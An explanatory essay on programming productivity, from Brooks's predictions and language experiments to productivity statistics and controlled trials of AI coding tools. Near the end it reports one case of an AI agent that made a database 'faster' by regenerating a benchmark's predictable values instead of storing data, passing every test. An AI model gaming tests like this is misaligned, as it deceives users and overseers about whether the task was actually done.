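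The paper became famous for a different result, a 28 to 1 ratio between the slowest programmer, who needed 170 hours to debug the algebra program, and the fastest, who needed 6. The computer scientist Lutz Prechelt later objected that this ratio exaggerates the differences between programmers, because it compares people who worked under different conditions, some of them in a lower-level language. But even a much smaller spread makes averages unreliable in groups of six. The spread of the results implies that the 170-hour programmer was in the batch group. Without that person, the batch average for the algebra program would have been about 26 hours, less than the average at the terminal. The maze result is more reliable, but this experiment can't establish whether time-sharing sped up debugging by a factor of 1.5, 3 or something else.

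### Later languages

If the move away from assembly language brought the largest gain, later languages should have brought smaller ones. In 1986 Brooks predicted a smaller gain from Ada, a language sponsored by the US Department of Defense. He thought Ada would contribute most by giving organisations that switched to it an occasion to train their programmers in modern design.

A 1993 experiment for the US Navy appears to contradict him. Paul Hudak and Mark Jones described it in *Haskell vs. Ada vs. C++ vs. Awk vs. ...* (1994). Experts in various languages each wrote a prototype of the same weapons-system component, which had to work out which ships and aircraft were inside which zones. The Haskell version took 10 hours and 85 lines of code, and the Ada version took 23 hours and 767 lines. The C++ version took 1,105 lines, but its author reported no time. A recent graduate with eight days'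 training in Haskell wrote another Haskell version in 8 hours.

That makes the Haskell program more than twice as fast to write as the Ada one, and nine times shorter. But most of the languages had only one programmer, who recorded their own time. The fastest prototype took 3 hours and was written in a dialect of Lisp, though its program was three times as long as the first Haskell one. The Navy also described the task loosely, so the participants made different decisions about what the prototype should do. Some of the variation in time therefore comes from essential work, which the experiment couldn't separate from the effect of the language.

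Prechelt fixed that problem by giving everyone an exact task. *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages* (2000) compared 80 programs, written by 74 people, that all turned telephone numbers into words from a dictionary. People who used the scripting languages Perl, Python, Rexx and Tcl reported taking at most half as much time as those who used C, C++ or Java, and their programs were about half the length. This fits Brooks's idea that programmers write lines at a constant rate. The study's main weakness is that the groups were recruited differently. Students wrote the Java programs, and most of those in C and C++, in a controlled experiment. The scripting programmers were volunteers from internet newsgroups who timed themselves, and people who volunteer for such a contest may be unusually good. Prechelt also found that the differences between programmers using the same language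 were on average at least as large as the differences between languages.

Studies of real programs avoid artificial tasks but give up experimental control. For *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub* (2014), Baishakhi Ray and colleagues examined 729 GitHub projects in 17 languages. They counted bug-fixing changes, adjusting for each project's size, age and number of developers. Language choice had a small but statistically significant association with the number of bug fixes, and functional languages such as Haskell had somewhat fewer than others.

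Emery Berger and colleagues then tried to reproduce the result in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019). They found errors in the data, such as human-language translation files that the original study had counted as TypeScript code because they had the same extension. The study had also identified bug fixes by searching for keywords in programmers' descriptions of their changes, which mislabelled many changes. After corrections, only four of the eleven languages that had shown a significant association still did, and the effects were very small. The study was about quality, so it doesn't contradict Prechelt's result on speed. But languages that let programmers work faster don't visibly reduce bugs per change, at least by this measure.

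### What the cost models assume

Managers bidding for contracts needed numerical estimates of the effect of tools, whether or not anybody had run an experiment. Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* surveyed the models they used to predict costs. Boehm's own model, COCOMO, drew on 63 completed projects and expert judgment. It estimates effort from the number of lines of code, then multiplies that estimate by weights for the project's conditions. A weight of 1 means average conditions, and a lower weight means less work.

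| Condition | Weight at worst rating | Weight at best rating | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of software tools | 1.24 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| Modern programming practices | 1.24 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| Wait for computer results | 1.15 | 0.87 | 1.3 |
| Experience with the language | 1.14 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| Ability of the programmers | 1.42 | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| Ability of the analysts | 1.46 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| Complexity of the product | 1.65 | 0.70 | 2.4 |

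On these weights, the best tools of the time beat the worst by a factor of 1.5, and the most able programmers and analysts together beat the least able by more than four. These are differences between whole teams, in which fast and slow people partly cancel out, so they are smaller than Sackman's ratio for individuals.

In COCOMO, the choice of language affects the estimated effort only through the number of lines. For small, familiar projects, effort rises with the number of lines to the power 1.05, so a language that needs a quarter of the lines cuts the estimate by a factor of 4^1.05, or about 4.3. The model assumes that programmers write lines at the same rate in any language, so it can't be used as evidence that they do. The estimate also covers only the work done after the team has agreed on the requirements, which leaves out much of the work that Brooks considered hardest.

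*Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes* describes the start of a successor model, meant partly to evaluate how improvements in software technology affect costs. When Boehm's group calibrated the new model in 2000, using 161 projects and expert judgment, the best tools again came out 1.5 times better than the worst. Tools had improved a great deal in the meantime, but the group had redefined the ratings to match. The ratio therefore compares projects from the same period and can't show how much all projects have changed over time.

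### Version control on Windows 2000

The strongest case for a large later gain is version control software, a tool that no small experiment would have tested. It records every change to a program's code. Modern systems also let people work on separate copies, called branches, and combine their changes automatically as long as no two people changed the same lines.

In the late 1990s Microsoft had no system that could do this for the 30 million lines of Windows 2000. Dan Luu's *Against essential and accidental complexity* describes how developers imitated branches by copying all the code and later merging the copies by hand. This was so laborious that any change to the main copy needed special approval. On a good day, the team of 5,000 people, including 1,400 developers, could merge 100 changes, or one per developer about every 14 working days. On a bad day, when errors stopped the whole program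 from building, it merged none.

Almost all of this difficulty was accidental, since the queue had nothing to do with what Windows should do. Luu estimates that the team could still have sped up at least tenfold. That estimate combines the effects of version control, better testing and faster computers, and it isn't based on measuring the team's output before and after. The number of merges is also an imperfect measure of progress, because a team that can merge only rarely will put more into each merge. Still, the figures show that the queue severely limited how often 1,400 people could merge their work. A programmer working alone on Prechelt's telephone task would never have faced that limit, so an experiment of that kind would have shown almost no benefit from version control.

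### Were the large gains over by 1986?

Brooks believed the most productive advances had already happened. With a year of his decade left, he wrote in the *Preface to the 20th Anniversary Edition* of *The Mythical Man-Month* that his prediction "seems safe". For single inventions, the measurements support his prediction. Even FORTRAN, which he considered part of the greatest advance of all, made whole assignments at General Motors only 2.5 times cheaper. The scripting languages, which mostly arrived after his essay, roughly halved the time for one small program. In the twelve-week project, halving the two weeks of coding would make the whole project only 1.09 times faster.

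FORTRAN's gain was larger partly because there was more coding to remove. A fivefold gain in coding would make the same twelve-week project only about 1.15 times faster. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, since Brooks had large systems in mind and 704 users were mostly solving equations. But they illustrate why the same improvement in a tool saves less time once the work it helps with has shrunk.

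Brooks was less convincing about how much accidental work remained. In 1995 he guessed that it was half or less of the total, which would limit the combined gain from all future tools to a factor of two. If Luu is even roughly right, a single project a few years later could have gained five times that much from better tools and faster computers. Brooks had doubted that faster computers would help and asked how much more speed a programmer could use, but the Windows team could have used a lot more.

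A tenfold gain from several improvements together would exceed that limit, but it wouldn't contradict Brooks's 1986 prediction, which covered only single developments. Brooks had managed the development of OS/360, a large IBM operating system, but still missed an obstacle that became serious only when teams grew to thousands of people. Anyone now estimating how much accidental work is left for AI to remove could make the same mistake.

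## Productivity over decades, and what it predicts for AI research

Records of whole projects over several decades show how fast output per programmer grew while tools kept improving, and some people use that history to predict what AI will do for AI research. The records can't isolate the effect of any one tool, because companies rarely change one thing at a time. In the ten years after a firm adopts a new language, it also buys faster computers, hires different people and takes on different work.

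### Counting what software does

Comparing productivity over decades requires a measure of output that doesn't depend on the programming language, which rules out lines of code. In the US Navy's experiment, the first Haskell prototype did roughly the same job as the Ada one in a ninth of the lines.

The usual alternative is the function point, which measures what a program does for its users. According to IEEE's *Functional Point Analysis*, Allan Albrecht of IBM introduced the method in 1979. Someone lists the program's inputs, outputs, queries, stored files and interfaces to other systems, weights each item by its complexity, and adds up the weights. The bakery's payroll program might have two input forms, two reports, one query, two files and a link to the bank. For items of average complexity, the standard weights are 4 for an input or query, 5 for an output, 10 for a file and 7 for an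 outside interface. With those weights, the program has 49 function points, whatever programming language it is written in.

Function points measure a program's essential complexity better than lines of code do, but they still miss much of it. A payslip counts as one output whether the pay depends on three rules or 80,000, although it may get a slightly higher weight if it draws on more data.

### What the project records show

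In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time*, Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues studied 602 projects from 32 Finnish companies, dating from 1978 to 2003. The projects produced an average of 0.21 function points per hour of work. At that rate, the bakery's program would take about 230 hours. Projects up to 1994 averaged 0.177, and those from 1997 onwards averaged 0.233. Productivity therefore rose by about a third over very roughly a decade, or around 3 per cent a year.

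Productivity doubled in banking but didn't change in manufacturing, which was the most productive sector throughout. Adjusted for project size, sector and type, productivity improved most clearly before the early 1990s, declined until about 1997, then recovered more gently. Differences between the companies that did the work accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in productivity, while the year accounted for only 8 per cent.

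A much larger database shows no lasting gain. QSM, which sells software estimation tools, has records of more than 10,000 business systems completed since 1980. The productivity index in QSM's *Long Term Trends in Software Development* (2024), which is based on size, effort and time, averaged 14.8 in the 1980s, 16.6 in the 1990s, 13.5 in the 2000s and 13.4 in the 2010s. QSM suspects that big, simple repairs for the year 2000 date problem inflated the 1990s figure. Output per hour also fell by nearly a quarter between the 1980s and the 2010s, because the average project shrank by 59 per cent in function points but took only 47 per cent fewer hours. QSM's *Has Software Productivity Declined Over Time?* also found a fall between 1996 and 2011, in a sample of 1,000 systems.

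QSM's explanation is that bigger projects score higher on every productivity measure, and projects have become smaller. The Finnish data only partly support this, because larger maintenance projects were more productive than smaller ones, but larger new development projects were not.

The consultant Donald Reifer found steady growth over much the same years. *Software productivity progress during the first decade of the 21st Century* (Reifer, 2017) compares benchmarks for 2000 and 2010, the later ones drawn from 1,000 projects. Productivity rose by 31.8 per cent in commercial projects and 17.1 per cent in defence. The data are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them.

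Economists use sales to measure software productivity. Fleming (2024), in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement*, divided the American software industry's revenue, adjusted for price changes, by its number of developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) makes a similar calculation for software publishers alone, using the hours of all their workers.

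| Series | Measure | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premraj and colleagues | Function points per hour | Up to 1994, and from 1997 | About 3% |
| QSM | Function points per hour | 1980s to 2010s | About −0.9% |
| Reifer, commercial | Lines of code per month of work | 2000–2010 | 2.8% |
| Reifer, defence | Lines of code per month of work | 2000–2010 | 1.6% |
| Fleming | Adjusted revenue per developer | 2002–2020 | 3.1% |
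| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Adjusted sales per hour | 1987–2025 | 9.7% |

Brooks ruled out a tenfold productivity gain within a decade from any single development. Such a gain requires growth of about 26 per cent a year, and at 3 per cent a year it would take 78 years.

### A tenfold gain in ten years

The yearly figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Information* compound to a tenfold gain in labor productivity for software publishers between 1987 and 1997, almost exactly the decade that Brooks's prediction covered. From 1998 to 2022, growth averaged only 2.9 per cent a year, similar to the better project records.

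But this doesn't mean that programmers were writing software ten times faster, because a publisher can sell another copy of a program with almost no extra work, and the number of personal computers was growing very quickly. Brooks anticipated this in 1986, when he wrote that using n copies of a program in effect multiplies its developers' productivity by n. He considered the mass market the most profound long-run trend in software engineering, and his most radical answer to essential complexity was to buy a program instead of building one.

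Official price indexes seem to show the same thing. In its *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that between 1985 and 2024 the price of software that companies write for their own use fell by 19 per cent, while the price of packaged software fell by 88 per cent.

The first of these figures depends heavily on assumptions, because software that a company writes for itself has no market price. When the Bureau began counting software as investment, it estimated the price mainly from what programmers cost. Parker and Grimm (2000), in *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment*, explain that this method assumed no economies of scale and little learning from one program to the next. The resulting index rose by 2 per cent a year between 1992 and 1998. The Bureau has since added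 productivity adjustments and packaged-software prices, and its current index falls by 0.3 per cent a year over the same period.

Price changes in packaged software are hard to measure too. Between 1997 and 2003 the official index fell by about 4 per cent a year, but *Seasonality and Prepackaged Software Price Indexes* estimates a fall of 16.8 per cent a year from detailed retail sales data. Fleming thinks the official figures for business software understated the annual price decline by 4.4 percentage points between 2015 and 2021. Economists calculate real output by dividing sales by a price index, so an error of that size could be larger than the 3 per cent growth they are trying to measure. *Understanding Software Productivity*, a survey of earlier measurement studies, concludes that the choice of measure determines how much improvement one sees, whether or not any took place.

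The same caution applies to crediting AI for the latest figures. Productivity at software publishers rose by 6.9 per cent in 2023, 4 per cent in 2024 and 12.9 per cent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But it also rose by 16.3 per cent in 2004, long before coding agents existed, and the official figure for 2023 was 0.5 per cent until it was revised in August 2026.

### Where the gains from tools go

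FORTRAN cut the cost of an assignment by more than half, and version control could free up a team of 1,400 developers, yet the measured productivity of whole projects has risen slowly, partly because many records leave out reused code. Suppose a team once wrote a system of 500 function points in 2,500 hours, or 0.2 function points an hour. Today a team takes 400 of those points from bought or open-source software and writes the other 100, spending 600 hours in total, including the time to fit everything together. The company gets the system with about a quarter of the work, but productivity appears to fall to 0.17 function points an hour in records that count only new and modified functions, as QSM's do.

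Reifer counts reused code, but weights a reused line at only 15 per cent of a new one, and a line carried over unchanged from an earlier version at 2 per cent. Those weights are sensible for estimating effort, but they keep most of the benefit of reuse out of the productivity figures. Open-source software is even harder to see in figures based on spending, since its price is zero.

The work has also become harder in ways that function points barely measure. QSM notes that business systems do much the same jobs as in the 1980s, but a payroll program that once ran overnight on a single mainframe may now run across several cloud services and exchange data with other systems all day. Some of the added difficulty is essential, because staff now expect to see their payslips on their phones, and some is accidental difficulty that came with the new tools. Slow productivity growth could therefore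 mean that tools removed little accidental work, or that they removed a lot and the industry added nearly as much back.

Growing demand can also make productivity gains harder to see, though it doesn't by itself lower output per hour. Parker and Grimm estimate that American investment in software, adjusted for price changes, grew by 24.6 per cent a year from 1959 to 1998. When software gets cheaper, companies take on projects that weren't worthwhile before, and they often use a tool's savings to add features or improve reliability instead of finishing sooner. Those gains don't show up as shorter schedules or smaller teams. The average team in QSM's records grew from 5.5 people to 6.9.

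### Tools inside AI research

AI researchers have also had powerful tools for years. To train a neural network, a program must work out how a small change to each weight, one of the network's adjustable numbers, would affect the loss. Researchers used to derive the formulas by hand and then code them. With automatic differentiation, the software records each arithmetic step as the network runs, then works backwards through the record, applying the chain rule of calculus to each step. Doing this for all the weights takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once. Nudging each weight separately to measure its effect would take a million extra runs for a network with a million weights.

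Frameworks such as PyTorch, which Facebook released in 2017, combine automatic differentiation with ready-made network parts and code for running them on graphics chips. A researcher can use one to describe a new network in a few dozen lines and start training it the same day. In Brooks's terms, most of the work saved is accidental, because the derivatives follow mechanically from the network's design. The researcher still has to choose the design, the data and the loss.

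Frameworks clearly save a lot of labour, but it is hard to say how much they sped up the field. Almost everyone adopted them, so there is no comparison group, and datasets, computing power and the number of researchers were all growing quickly at the same time. Frameworks also changed what people attempted. Few researchers would have tried networks with hundreds of varied layers if they had to derive every formula by hand. Luu's objection to estimates of accidental work also applies here.

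Automated machine learning, or AutoML, went further and took over some of the researcher's choices. The researcher lists the options, such as the number of layers or the size of each training step, and picks a score to maximise. The software trains a model with some of the settings and uses the results to decide which to try next. One common method, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model that estimates the score of each untried setting and how uncertain that estimate is, then tries settings with a high estimated score or high uncertainty.

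In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalls the immense hype around AutoML during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, and says AutoML never changed his job. That is one person's experience, but there are good reasons why AutoML would have had a limited effect. It needs a training run for every setting it tries, and it can only choose among options that people have given it.

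### Tools that build better tools

People who expect AI to bring steady gains can draw on this history in an argument with five steps:

1. Programmers have long used their tools to build better tools.
2. Some of those tools brought large gains on particular tasks.
3. Productivity on whole projects still grew by only a few per cent a year, with no sign of running away.
4. AI is another tool of this kind.
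5. So AI will bring steady gains to AI research too.

Compilers illustrate the first step. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, then use the old version to compile the new one. Tim Hart and Mike Levin did this for Lisp at MIT in 1962. If the new version produces faster code, compiling it again with itself makes the compiler run faster too. Another round produces exactly the same program, and the developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, check for this as a test that nothing has gone wrong. To improve the compiler further, a person has to think of another change.

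An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose a new generation of tools takes twelve weeks to build, four for design and eight for routine work, and each generation doubles the speed of routine work. Successive generations then take 12, 8, 6 and 5 weeks, and the time never drops below the four weeks needed for design. If each generation also doubled the speed of design, they would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 weeks, and any number of generations would fit into 24 weeks. On paper, progress would then run away, but a single week of experiments that no tool could shorten would prevent this, because every generation would take at least a week. Repeated doubling is also an optimistic assumption, since people tend to find the easiest improvements first.

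Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential, for related reasons. He thinks agents will be good at improving a single number, such as the loss on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He also doubts that people can direct large numbers of agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. We can test his forecast against measurements of the recent pace of AI progress.

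The main reply is that step 4 is wrong. Earlier tools never took over choosing what to build, designing it or judging whether it worked. Compilers translate code that people have written, and automated test programs run tests that people have devised. The productivity records therefore cover a period when humans did nearly all the design work, and they include no tool that could do it. Lambert himself expects language models to go from writing low-level code to choosing network architectures and running minor experiments.

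AutoML complicates this reply, because it did choose and test designs, and no runaway progress followed. But people supplied the list of options it chose from and the score it used to judge them. It couldn't read the record of a failed run, work out what had gone wrong and propose something new. A language model can at least try to do this, but we need experiments to find out whether it succeeds often enough to matter.

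Step 3 is also weaker than it looks because the records are uncertain by several percentage points a year, mostly concern business software, and average over occasional large jumps. Even without runaway acceleration in AI research, a one-off gain as large as the 2.5-fold saving that General Motors got from FORTRAN would be a big change for the field.

### Evidence that could settle the comparison

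We can't tell from the share of code that AI writes whether it removes the essential complexity of software. Compilers have written nearly all machine code for decades, but people have still had to design the software.

Amdahl's law suggests a better test. Suppose a research team records its hours and finds that 40 per cent go on routine coding and debugging. A tool that does only that work can make the team at most 1.67 times faster. If the speed-up levels off near that limit as models improve, AI looks like another compiler. If the team becomes three times faster on the same kind of project, with the same compute and equally reliable results, AI must be doing some of the other work. The team would have to classify its hours before adopting the tool, because people disagree about which difficulties are accidental and could otherwise fit the categories to the result.

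A more direct test is to have an agent and experienced researchers separately choose experiments for the same problem, with equal compute, and compare what they find. If the agent does as well without help, the comparison with compilers no longer holds for that part of the work, but it would still hold if the agent did well only after a person had narrowed down the options.

Neither result would show that AI progress speeds itself up. That would require each generation of models to shorten the time needed for the next improvement of similar size, after accounting for added staff and chips. AI companies have been adding both, so faster releases could come from spending alone.

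## Controlled trials of AI coding tools

In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides who may use a tool, so other differences between the groups should roughly cancel out. Records of past projects don't have this advantage. In trials of AI coding tools, the effect on task time has ranged from a 56 per cent cut to a 19 per cent increase.

### Trials of code completion

Early versions of GitHub Copilot suggested lines or whole functions as a programmer typed. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 trial in which 95 freelance programmers were asked to write a toy web server in JavaScript, some with Copilot and some without. The instructions stated which error code to return in each situation, and the programmers could see the twelve tests their program had to pass. Among those who finished, people with Copilot took 71 minutes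 on average and people without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 21 to 89 per cent. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

Much larger trials tracked developers doing their ordinary jobs. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an anonymous electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023 the firms gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot before the others. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which colleagues review before accepting.

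Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5 per cent of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and sign-ups reached 42.5 per cent only after two reminders several months later. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who took up Copilot because of the offer. For example, if an offer raises a group's output by 5 per cent and its use of the tool by 20 percentage points, the additional users produce about 25 per cent more on average.

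By this method, Copilot raised the number of completed pull requests by 26 per cent, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which implies a 95 per cent range of about 6 to 46 per cent. The separate estimates were 27 per cent at Microsoft, 18 per cent at Accenture and 54 per cent at the third firm, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. Accenture had abandoned another trial after a layoff affected 42 per cent of the participants. That trial's estimate, a 39 per cent fall, was very uncertain, and including it would lower the combined gain to 21 per cent.

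*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports Google's attempt to time engineers precisely on a realistic task. Google asked 96 of its engineers to add message logging to ten files of code they had not seen before. Half could use three AI features, including code completion and a box for requesting changes in plain English. They took 96 minutes on average, and the others took 114. After adjustment for seniority and other differences between the engineers, the estimated time saving was 21 per cent, but the range was from 40 per cent less time to 3 per cent more.

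### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wanted to test AI on work that developers would have done anyway. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), it recruited 16 developers who had each worked on an open-source program for about five years. The programs averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, that took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each job. Because the jobs were defined before the coin flip, developers couldn't inflate the result by using AI to split the same work into more pull requests.

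Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a range of 2 to 39 per cent.

Screen recordings give some idea of why the developers were slower with AI. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for the output and check it. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9 per cent of their time and waiting took 4 per cent, which would be about 15 minutes of a job that took 119 minutes with AI instead of 100. In the version of Amdahl's law that includes checking, AI added more work than it saved, and the difference was 19 per cent of the original time.

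METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their programs very well, the programs were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about each project. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. But the trial was too small to test the explanations separately, and METR warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

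### How fast people thought they were

The developers in METR's trial expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. If they had been right, a job that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 80 minutes with it instead of 119, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Expert forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 per cent and machine learning researchers 38 per cent.

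The developers predicted reasonably well which jobs would take longest, but they misjudged the effect of AI. The freelancers in the Copilot trial erred in the other direction, guessing that the tool had made them 35 per cent more productive, which was less than the measured gain. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, gave the same average guess. In both trials, using the tool seems to have done little to change people's estimates of its effect.

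Thomas (2026), in the German article *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören*, describes another mismatch. In a three-week trial with 106 developers at a large software company, Copilot had no detectable effect on the number of code changes, the number of pull requests or the time spent, yet 84 per cent reported positive changes in their daily work. A trial that short could easily miss a real gain. People can also value a tool for making work less tiring, as some of METR's developers reported.

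*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that surveys are still the most common evidence about developer productivity. The trials give a reason to be cautious about surveys, including those of AI researchers. Someone who reports working twice as fast may be right, but we can't tell from the report alone.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

Critics of METR's result often say that the models tested were too old. Bennett calls this argument flimsy in *Let's talk about LLMs*, because people have made the same claim for each new generation of models. But tools can improve steadily even if enthusiasts exaggerate each improvement, and METR's next trial gives the critics some support.

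That trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. By then, many open-source developers had started using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. With AI, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time, with a range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

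METR doesn't trust these figures. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that more developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants said they held back some tasks in case the coin flip assigned them to work without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

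An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that AI shortens from 2 hours to 1.8, and one that it shortens from 20 hours to 2. Over all ten tasks, AI makes the developer 2.1 times as fast. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured speed is only 1.1 times as fast as without AI.

METR therefore thinks that its estimates probably understate the benefit, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. Both conclusions are plausible, but the first relies partly on developers' expectations. Developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and METR's first trial had shown how wrong such expectations can be. The refusals show that developers like working with AI, but are weaker evidence of how much time it saves them.

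Agents also make time harder to measure. A developer might work on one task while an agent works on another, then record an hour for each. If each task would have taken an hour without AI, the records show no speedup, even though the developer finished both in one hour.

Each of METR's proposed remedies has a drawback. Paying more for short, intensive experiments might persuade people to give up AI for a while, but the experiments would cover less of their normal work. If each person had to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, nobody could hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. Assigning set tasks would solve the selection problem but lose the main strength of METR's design, which was that developers chose real work.

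### What separates large effects from small ones

| Trial | AI tools | Work | Outcome | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | Set task, new program | Time | −56% | −89% to −21% |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–23 | Ordinary work at three firms | Pull requests | +26% | +6% to +46% |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's tools, 2024 | Set task, unfamiliar code | Time | −21% | −40% to +3% |
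| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | Own tasks, familiar code | Time | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| METR follow-up, returning developers | Agents and other tools, late 2025 | Own tasks | Time | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| METR follow-up, new developers | Agents and other tools, late 2025 | Own tasks | Time | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The largest saving came on a small, self-contained task with complete instructions. Becker and colleagues point out that such a program is also likely to resemble much of the code that models learn from. The only clear slowdown was among experts working on large programs they already knew. The type of task and familiarity with the code probably both matter, but the two trials also differed in tools, participants and pay, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

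The follow-up doesn't fit this explanation very well. Its new recruits included people working on smaller and newer programs, where AI should have helped more, yet their estimated time saving was smaller than the returning developers'. The ranges for the two estimates overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. It's also possible that the developers who expected the most from AI chose not to take part.

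The evidence on how experience affects the gains is also mixed. Less experienced developers gained more in the freelance trial and in the three firms' experiments. At Google, senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

These trials also don't show whether agents help more than code completion. The oldest tool had the biggest effect, but it was tested on the easiest kind of task. METR's group of returning developers provides the closest thing to a fair comparison. Their result changed from a slowdown to a probable speed-up within about a year, but the tasks and the pay had changed along with the tools.

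Results also depend on what researchers measure. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 productivity-related measures in the research on AI coding assistants, while a single study typically used five. They concluded that assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't yet support a simple conclusion for every setting.

The results on quality were mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved about 10 per cent more of the pull requests from developers who adopted Copilot, but at Accenture the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17 per cent. *Echoes of AI* (2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for someone else to change later, using 151 participants, mostly professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java program, choosing whether to use AI, and the AI users took about 31 per cent less time. In the second phase,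 other developers each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI. Those who received AI-assisted code showed no significant difference in speed or code quality from those who didn't. The program had only about 2,000 lines, though, so this doesn't rule out the bloat that McKinney reported near 100,000 lines.

In a 2026 trial at Anthropic, Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior engineers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, then tested their understanding of it. Engineers who used AI weren't significantly faster than those who didn't, and they scored 17 per cent lower on the test. If a program is partly a theory in its developers' heads, a trial that measures only time can miss a loss of understanding.

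### Did AI save only accidental work?

The results seem at first to fit Brooks's argument. In the freelance trial, someone else had already decided what to build, and AI cut the time needed to build it by more than half. METR's developers had to fit their changes to the unwritten rules of a large program, and AI slowed them down.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes a gap between a program's stated requirements and what people want, which tests can't detect. In one example, an agent had to speed up a simple database. It made the database six times faster and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing any data. Nobody had thought to write down that a database must store what users give it. The freelance and Google trials counted a task as finished once the program passed its tests, so they couldn't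 measure how well AI closes that gap.

The idea that AI saved accidental work and failed at essential work is only a guess, because none of the trials divided developers' time this way. METR labelled activities such as reading and writing code, but a developer may read code to understand a design or to find the name of a function. The slowdown could also have come from accidental difficulties, such as waiting for the AI and unreliable output. METR had preliminary evidence that agents running without help could often implement the core of a requested change in some of the same programs, but left out documentation or tests, or broke formatting rules. Those failures look more like neglected routine work than a failure to understand the problem.

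The experts' knowledge also complicates the comparison. After five years on a program, they had already worked out much of its design, so some of the tasks may have involved little new essential work. AI might have slowed them down simply because they were already fast at the non-essential work.

A measured saving sets a lower limit on the share of time spent on work that the tool could speed up or replace. If Copilot cut the time for the web server by 56 per cent, that share was at least 56 per cent. A small saving doesn't set an upper limit, because checking the output may cancel out a large gain elsewhere. A better test would vary the instructions as well as the tool. Half of the developers in each group would get a complete specification, and the others would get a short request and a client to question. If AI saved much less time for developers given the short request, that would support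 Brooks's view more directly than comparing trials with different people and programs.

### What a trial with fixed tasks leaves out

To compare times with and without AI, METR needed tasks that developers would do either way. The comparison therefore excludes the gain from projects they would attempt only with AI. Luu said estimates of accidental work overlook the same kind of gain. Some participants in the follow-up said agents had changed which tasks they took on, so the time saved may not reflect the value gained.

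The trials with exact timing also covered short pieces of work. METR asked developers to split anything over two hours into smaller parts, and Google designed its task to take no more than three hours, so someone had already done some of the planning that a longer project requires. The three firms' experiments ran for months, but they counted pull requests, not finished products. Faster individual work may also create more work for colleagues. Using non-randomized data from 718 firms, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that code review limited the gains from agents.

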